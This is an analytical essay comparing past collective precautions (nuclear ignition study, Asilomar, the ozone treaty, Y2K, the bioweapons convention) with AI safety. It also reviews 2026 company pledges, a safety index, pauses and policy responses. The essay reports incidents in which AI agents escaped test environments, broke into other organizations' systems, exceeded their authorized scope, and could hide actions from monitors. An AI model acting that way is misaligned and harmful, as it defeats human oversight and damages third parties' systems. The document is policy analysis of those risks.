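| Year-2000 computer fault | Banking, power and other services | Programmers | Mostly the computers' owners | An estimated $300–600 billion | Scattered, mostly minor failures |
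| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Deliberate epidemics | Governments and scientists | Governments that gave up the weapons | Weapons programs, and about $1.4 million a year for the treaty in 2020 | No widespread use, but a huge secret Soviet program |

### A calculation on everyone's behalf

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the planet. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in the argument. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ordered the study mentioned above, still took the idea seriously enough to consult Arthur Compton, one of the bomb project's leaders, in person. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck attributed to Compton the view that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity (Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the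 Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the odds of catastrophe had exceeded about three in a million. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive, so that limit allowed for about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people not yet born. Bethe later insisted that the physicists had shown ignition to be impossible and had never worked with such a probability, so Buck may have misunderstood.

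The physicists did their main calculations before the first test, but the best-known written account, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946. Where the three were uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous case, and still found that hot air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. At the most extreme temperatures, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a million kilograms of completely burned bomb material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms. They nevertheless called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and rested on few experiments.

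A handful of people therefore made this decision for everyone on Earth in secret, without input from the public or any legislature. Germany was a separate risk. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg had given him no final answer about whether a chain reaction could be controlled. If the danger had been real, the American check would not have protected anyone from a German bomb.

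Good physicists could also get this sort of calculation wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In *The Precipice*, Ord cites this mistake as a reason not to be too comfortable about the earlier success. The ignition study is a fine example of care that took little effort and settled the question, but it relied on a theory that let physicists calculate the answer, and nobody has an equivalent theory of what a much more capable AI would do.

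### The biologists' pause

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses. Nobody had fallen ill from such work, and the signatories couldn't enforce the request, but scientists generally complied.

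About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed to end the pause and match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They still ruled out a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

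The biologists had unusually good reasons to hold back. They would probably have been the first infected, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them they could be liable for accidents. Few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the NIH for money. Most scientists were giving up only months of work, and nobody had yet built an industry on the technique.

Restraint became harder once scientists had something to win. In 1978 several groups were competing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team took its materials to a high-security military laboratory in England to comply with the rules. A group at the University of California had used a piece of bacterial DNA before the NIH certified it, and later destroyed the results. Genentech, a new company, won. It had built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the rules did not restrict this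 method in the same way. The groups mostly followed the rules, but the rules gave Genentech an advantage because they restricted it least.

Asilomar also failed the test of coverage. The organizers kept biological weapons off the agenda to concentrate on accidents. Soviet scientists attended, and around the same time their government was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organization to apply modern biology to weapons.

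### Replacing the dangerous product

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs, which were harmless to breathe. Nielsen points out that the market replaced an obvious danger with one that took decades to understand. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would break down ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

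Du Pont supported the treaty after some hesitation, even though it was the largest CFC manufacturer. It had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier. Nielsen thinks the company acted mostly out of foresighted self-interest, and wonders whether the treaty would have succeeded if Du Pont had opposed it.

The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost Americans $21 billion over the long run and bring them $3,575 billion in benefits if other countries joined, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would still have brought $1,373 billion in benefits, or 65 times the cost. At that ratio, a large country would act even if it cared only about its own citizens and expected everyone else to free-ride.

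Poorer countries had less reason to pay, so richer ones set up a fund to help them. By 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion, and the fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. Approvals have averaged less than $130 million a year since 1991, far less than the world may now spend on AI safety, although the fund's total excludes what industry and its customers paid. The fund reports that developing countries have phased out about 510,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, adjusted for how much damage each does. That works out to at most about $8,800 in grants per tonne.

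Scientists can also check compliance with the treaty without relying on anybody's honesty, by measuring the gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions dropped again. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a similar gap, still unresolved, between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, and estimates based on atmospheric measurements.

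HFC-23 is one of the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a family of gases that includes many CFC substitutes. HFCs spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, so in 2016 countries agreed to reduce them too. Money for both tasks is now short. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the treaty's expert panel put the need for 2027 to 2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Governments agreed on $695 million, and allAfrica also reports that only $360 million of that is new. For the previous three years, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1*, new contributions were to be about $526 million. Even this treaty, perhaps the most successful of its kind, is receiving about half of what its experts say it needs. Its past success clearly hasn't made donors eager to keep paying, though the panel's estimate may be generous and the ozone layer is still recovering.

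### The year-2000 bill

Programmers once saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so in 2000 many systems would have behaved as though it were 1900. The repair was tedious but well understood. Programmers had to find every date in a program, then either store all four digits of the year or make the program treat low numbers as years in the 2000s. They could test the result by setting the computer's clock forward.

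Gartner, a research company, estimated the worldwide cost of fixing the Year 2000 computer bug at $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. That was about 1% of one year's US GDP, spread over several years. Jones wants at least 1% of GDP spent on AI safety every year, but companies and governments have shown that they will spend hundreds of billions of dollars to prevent a failure that hasn't happened yet.

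They had a better reason to spend it than most AI companies have to pay for safety. A bank that ignored the fault risked losing its own records and customers, no matter who else had fixed theirs. Most of the money therefore protected the organization that spent it, so the repair should not count as overcoming free-riding, even though it involved far more money and actors than the ozone treaty.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people soon asked whether the Y2K repairs had been necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted, because few problems arose in countries that had done little, such as Italy and Russia, or in the many small businesses that had ignored the warnings. Defenders answered that these countries relied less on old custom-built software. Countries that started late could also use tools and corrected programs that others had already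 paid for.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that the last hundred billion dollars spent on Y2K achieved little, but it is much weaker evidence about the first ten billion, which presumably went to the most important systems. The bug also did real harm. In Sheffield, England, it made a hospital computer miscalculate mothers' ages and give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

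### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons. It had 189 member states by 2025, but it has no formal system for checking that they comply. Negotiators spent years on a legally binding agreement to strengthen it, until the talks collapsed in 2001.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention but broke it with a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, didn't admit the military was responsible until 1992.

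In 2020 Ord wrote that the Biological Weapons Convention had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The budget is probably still in the low millions. The United Nations disarmament office's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five staff members and an intern as the meeting's secretariat. If we assume that each staff member costs $200,000 to $300,000 a year, the five together cost $1 million to $1.5 million, before the cost of meetings.

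The chemical weapons treaty has a proper inspectorate. The OPCW, which runs it, approved spending of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). Comparing this with the biological weapons convention's budget is slightly unfair, because chemical inspectors had to watch countries destroy large stocks of weapons, and biological weapons are harder to inspect for. The McDonald's comparison can mislead too, since governments also spend money on biological security outside the convention's budget. Canada alone is putting $4.5 million (presumably Canadian dollars) into a three-year project to strengthen the convention in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. Ord's figure is therefore a good measure of what states are willing to pay for jointly, but not of their total spending.

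More money wouldn't solve the convention's main problem, which is that its members decide by consensus. They had three days for their December 2025 meeting, but they couldn't agree on a program of work or rules of procedure and closed it on the first day. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes talks on strengthening the treaty in August 2026. Delegates refused in public to accept wording they had approved in private, and the chair told them to go home and think about whether they wanted "to be serious". By the second day they had formally agreed on 90.6% of the draft, but none of it binds anyone unless they accept all of it. The session ended with only a brief procedural report.

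Richard Guthrie, who writes these reports, still thinks the convention played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. He may be right, but many governments didn't much want these weapons anyway, because they are hard to control and can infect the side that uses them. The United States gave up its program in 1969, before the convention existed, when it already had nuclear weapons.

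### How AI compares

Each successful case had some helpful conditions, though none had all of them. The harm was visible, a cheap substitute existed, few actors had to cooperate, or people knew how to fix the problem.

Visible harm helped prompt action on ozone, but biologists and physicists took precautions before anyone was hurt, because they understood how a disaster might happen and were doing the work themselves. AI has plenty of visible failures, and companies have commercial reasons to fix those that annoy or endanger customers. But a catastrophe caused by AI far more intelligent than people is harder to show in advance. Nielsen notes that if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. Skeptics reasonably ask for a specific scenario, but any scenario people can describe will leave out the dangers that only a superior intelligence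 could discover.

Nielsen also believes that humanity responds better the worse it expects a threat to be. That is encouraging only if people can agree on the threat, which is harder with AI than with ozone. He says some companies are spreading doubt to serve their own interests.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but customers pay for AI's general ability to reason and act, and much of the danger comes from that same ability. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that with technology "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Narrow systems could replace general ones for some purposes, since an AI that predicts protein shapes doesn't need to know how to persuade anyone, but they would be a poor replacement for an AI that does the work of a research department.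 Research on new refrigerants helped get rid of CFCs, whereas safety research could speed up general AI by making it more attractive to buyers.

The small number of frontier developers is more favorable to collective care, but it may not last. Nielsen observes that GPT-3 seemed huge and expensive in 2020, and that four years later many freely available models were far better. Ozone negotiators had an easier task because a few large manufacturers made most of the chemicals, and building a chemical factory remained harder than copying an AI model. Year-2000 computer repairs succeeded with millions of actors, but only because one company's neglect did limited damage to everyone else.

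Researchers know how to fix some failures of AI but not others. In the experiment described earlier, AI agents reduced deception and other measurable faults. As with the work on two-digit dates, somebody could run a test and see the result improve. Researchers have no established way to ensure that an AI much more capable than its overseers is safe, and the philosophical problems that worry Dai by definition have no known fix.

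The size of the sacrifice may matter more than any of these conditions. In the successful cases, the people who had to act usually gave up little compared with what they stood to lose. The physicists spent some time on a calculation, the biologists postponed a few experiments, and Du Pont could sell something else. Companies that spent heavily on the year-2000 fault were protecting themselves. An AI developer that holds back its best system may give up most of its expected revenue, and a government may also fear losing military power. None of the five cases tests whether people will accept losses on that scale mainly to protect others.

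### What the record leaves out

People can study only histories in which someone survived to study them. Suppose an outside observer thinks it equally likely that a civilization has a 99% chance of surviving its dangerous technologies or a 50% chance. After watching one planet survive, the observer would favor the safer theory by about two to one. The planet's inhabitants can't draw that conclusion so easily, because they would find a record of survival whichever theory was true. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this effect an "anthropic shadow". Some philosophers disagree, and think that finding oneself alive is evidence for theories that made survival likely.

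Survivorship bias affects the five cases unequally. If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to study the decision, so the fact that it didn't is weak evidence that the decision process was sound. Billions of people would have survived a failure to fix the Y2K bug or protect the ozone layer, so those successes are stronger evidence. We can also learn from smaller accidents such as Sverdlovsk and Castle Bravo, where secrecy and scientific error defeated precautions.

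Successful prevention distorts the record in the other direction, because it looks like wasted money. The best remedy is to work out what would have happened without it. For ozone, scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Quiggin's comparison of careful and careless countries gives a rougher estimate for computers. There is no good comparison for recombinant DNA. Most of the feared organisms were probably less dangerous than people thought, and James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the alarm. But it was still reasonable to ask for a short pause while nobody knew this.

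The same difficulty will arise with AI. A launch with a 5% risk of catastrophe will end safely 95% of the time, so a safe launch does little to show whether a system carries that risk or none. A company could have several safe launches in a row before a catastrophe, and anyone who judges its precautions only by the results will probably conclude that they were excessive.

### What five cases can support

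These five cases give only a doubtful estimate of the odds of success next time. If the biological weapons treaty counts as a failure because of the Soviet program and the other four cases count as successes, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for small samples, puts the chance at 71%. The rule adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, which gives 5/7.

But the five cases aren't a random sample. Leaded gasoline, asbestos, carbon dioxide emissions and the nuclear arms race would be equally reasonable choices. If all four count as failures, adding them lowers the estimate to 5/11, or 45%. Adding aviation and the eradication of smallpox could raise it again. The estimate depends more on the choice of cases than on anything about AI, and it treats igniting the atmosphere and misreading a date as the same kind of event.

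These cases show that people sometimes take collective care before disaster strikes. They also show that a small budget is sometimes enough, and that a treaty can be inadequate even when nearly every country has joined. For forecasts about AI, the cases are most useful for identifying which facts to look for, such as whether outsiders can detect cheating and whether the companies that must hold back have something else to sell.

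## Whether warnings make AI companies and governments more careful

People who are hopeful about AI safety often assume that companies and governments will be more careful once they can see the danger. The first serious test of this assumption came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of the environments where companies were testing or training them and got into other organizations' computers, and the companies halted some of their most advanced work. How much hope these responses justify depends on what prompted each one, what anyone gave up, how long it lasted and who could reverse it.

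### Promises made in advance

In July 2023, before anything had gone badly wrong, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and never came close to providing the promised 20%. The pledge included no reporting requirement, so outsiders had no way to check.

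The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. Epoch AI says OpenAI's spending on compute has tripled every year. If its computing power has grown at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of what the company had three years later.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more specific. It sorted AI models into safety levels, based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set out the safeguards each level required. If a model became dangerous enough for a higher level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models or delay their release. Except in extreme emergencies, this commitment did not depend on what competitors did. The policy had some effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards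 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026 and dropped the unconditional commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some citing competitors.

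By then, the companies' models had become far more capable, and nobody had shown that the danger was smaller than the companies had thought in 2023. The promises therefore weakened as the danger came closer, contrary to the hopeful forecast. A defender could answer that a company that stops alone may only give its place to a less careful rival, and that admitting this is better than making a promise it won't keep. That is a reasonable defense of the new policy, but it also means that the old one would have failed when it was needed.

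In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several "well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause too. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, didn't believe Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown.

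Conditional promises may change nothing, even when they are sincere. If three companies each promise to stop when the other two do, they all keep their word whether they all stop or all carry on. For them to stop together, somebody has to set a date, specify which work must stop and check that it has. The Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

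### Grades before the incidents

The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, grades AI companies' safety practices twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected public documents, news reports and survey answers from five of the nine companies. Seven outside experts then used 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, to give each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six results to get each company's overall grade.

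| Company | Overall grade and score | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ starts at 2.3, and the institute rounds the other companies' scores down.)

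Since the previous edition, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta rose. These changes are a little uncertain, because the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer. The low grades for existential safety matter more here. That domain covers a company's strategy for avoiding catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its own models, and its support for safety research. The reviewers called even the more constructive efforts "entirely inadequate."

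Averaging also lets openness make up for weak protection. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing, which counts as much toward its total as its D+ for existential safety. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute had organized. Companies could reasonably object to losing marks on these two. The institute also can't verify what companies report about themselves, and says it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a good safety culture.

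The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about a month before the first of the summer's major incidents, so its grades are a useful baseline. A later edition may show whether the incidents improved the companies' usual practices as well as causing a few pauses.

### The pauses

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without authorization. The following month, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28.

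OpenAI had to stop again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it halted training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used. The company fixed these and resumed training on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

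OpenAI responded faster the second time. Its first pause came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while the second seems to have begun on September 20, the day the model reached the internet. But the first pause hadn't prevented a second incident.

Outsiders had little influence over when the second pause ended. OpenAI disclosed that it had resumed training on October 23, so for 22 days, twice the length of the pause, the public didn't know it was over. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that evaluate AI safety, had reported weaknesses from an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed everything affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they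 had not verified the fixes.

The pause was still costly. OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, or roughly $1.5 billion for every 11 days. The loss must have been well below that, since the company kept serving customers and could use idle chips for other work. But even a fifth of that amount would be $300 million, a large sum to lose on a pause that no law required.

OpenAI may have made a larger sacrifice by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This is better evidence of foresight than either training pause, because OpenAI acted on a test result before any customer had used the model. But the company still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and businesses have their own reasons not to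 want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. In August it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers. Its public explanation was less impressive. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the faulty setup rather than the models' goals, but later backed away from that claim, according to a list of criticisms that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

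| Response | What prompted it | What the company gave up | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge | A forecast | Part of its computing power, in theory | The team lasted less than a year |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | A forecast | Freedom to advance without safeguards | About two and a half years |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Agents attacked another company | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
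| OpenAI's second training pause | A model reached the internet | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results | A planned public release | No end date announced in September |
| Anthropic's pauses | Claude got into outside systems | Some tests and higher-risk training | Several weeks |

In all six cases, the company that made the sacrifice could end it without anyone else's permission. Even inside the companies, it is often unclear who can insist on stopping. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override its safety advisory group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release over senior executives' objections.

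### Calls to slow down

The incidents also changed what some company leaders said in public. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable so that work on the risks can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He proposed letting independent evaluators work inside companies with the same kind of access as employees. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China.

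Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies might keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would do nothing about accidents inside a company, where the summer's incidents began. Employees added to the pressure with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but it gives them no power to stop a training run.

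Some warnings have led to action. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, which is large compared with the rest of the safety field's budget. Some of that money may not pay for independent evaluation, though, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and Anthropic itself says there are no standards yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

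Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment, but argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because they had commercial secrets to protect. A separate METR study of Anthropic, published on November 5, shows the value and limits of access. METR used internal data and interviews to conclude that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He said the company had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing others how to go faster, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

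A company that works twice as fast as last year would have to pause for half the year to keep to last year's pace. OpenAI's 11 days are about 3% of a year. Amodei made his appeal while METR was still doing its study, so the doubling doesn't show that he broke his word.

Amodei (2026) doesn't want a long stop to AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and Amodei believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The November essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The laws would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human direction, and govern the overall pace of frontier AI development. Anthropic says it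 has started to follow these principles voluntarily.

Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. The question is fair because fear of authoritarian rivals is not a reason to reject a pause that includes them.

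In the argument over Anthropic's sincerity, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, cited its compute deals worth $500 billion, its weaker scaling policy and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei answered with a list of costly choices, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and quarreling with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks circumstances forced some of them. Both lists seem largely accurate, but neither settles whether Anthropic is careful enough, because a company can give up revenue for safety and still spend most of its money on advancing AI. The criticism may have had some effect, since Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should mostly leave states free to go further.

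### What governments have done

The American government had already shown in June that it could restrict a model quickly. Citing national security, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Future of Life Institute says similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. The companies could end their own pauses, but they could not lift these restrictions. However, the restrictions limited who could use a model, not how companies trained the next one, and they came before the July attack.

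After the attack, the government chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes controls aimed at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or gain unintended access to other systems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. A few days before the signing, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on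 brakes".

The accord now has some deadlines. At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The auditors may therefore start a month before the companies have agreed on the standards to audit against. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, although her firm sells such assessments and would profit from stricter rules.

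The accord also leaves out DeepSeek and Mistral, two of the three companies that failed the safety index. The third, xAI, is covered through its parent company, SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies under existing law, and a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027.

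American states have passed binding laws. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also requires audits. Penalties can be small compared with the industry's budgets. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026. An audit may therefore influence companies more than a fine, if customers and investors take the result into account.

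The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine it for refusing.

Legislators had drafted all of these laws before the attack on Hugging Face. The laws show that governments can act on forecasts, which is encouraging, but they are not evidence that the summer's incidents made governments stricter. The US government responded to those incidents mainly with a voluntary accord and an investigation.

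The incidents may have made it easier for the United States and China to talk. In September the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. In the official statements quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", while Beijing calls it AI. On November 10 Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

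When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for more coordination on AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had tightened restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Beijing objected. Neither the dialogue nor an incident channel obliges either government to hold back a model, but the channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if agents from one country attacked computers in the other without orders.

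### Two readings of the same record

OpenAI stopped training its best models during an expensive race, though no law or treaty required it to, and delayed a release it could have sold. Anthropic also stopped some of its work. These decisions are evidence that competition does not prevent all restraint. Dai's argument about visible and hidden problems assumes that company leaders will sometimes halt for a danger they can see. Some of his readers doubted that assumption, but the pauses support it.

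But the pauses were too short to test the incentive to race much. A company with a two-month lead can stop for 11 days and still be ahead. It is much less clear what the company would do if the repairs took six months and its rivals kept going, and the weakening of the earlier pledges suggests it would look for a reason to resume. The companies also had selfish reasons to stop, because an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Even a company indifferent to human extinction might therefore have paused to repair its defenses.

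A short pause also suits a security failure unusually well. Engineers can find the hole, close it and have other agents try to get through again, so a company knows roughly what has to happen before it restarts. Even then, OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Companies have no comparable fix for an AI that understands its overseers well enough to behave during tests.

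Companies and governments have responded even less to the philosophical questions that concern Dai. No company has announced a pause over uncertainty about whether its systems can suffer or reason well about values. The accord's four layers concern security and dangerous weapons, and none of Amodei's five principles or the safety index's 37 indicators is specifically about philosophical competence. The pauses also gave little extra time for philosophical work. Even if 30 people work on these problems, 11 days amounts to less than one person-year.

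This is partly because philosophical mistakes rarely produce an obvious warning. But GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, apparently because of a poor result on an internal test, which suggests that a warning can work without an accident. Researchers could try to produce similar results for philosophy, for instance by showing that a model endorses arguments containing planted errors. A company might ignore such a result, especially if its customers didn't care, but its leaders would at least have something specific to fix.
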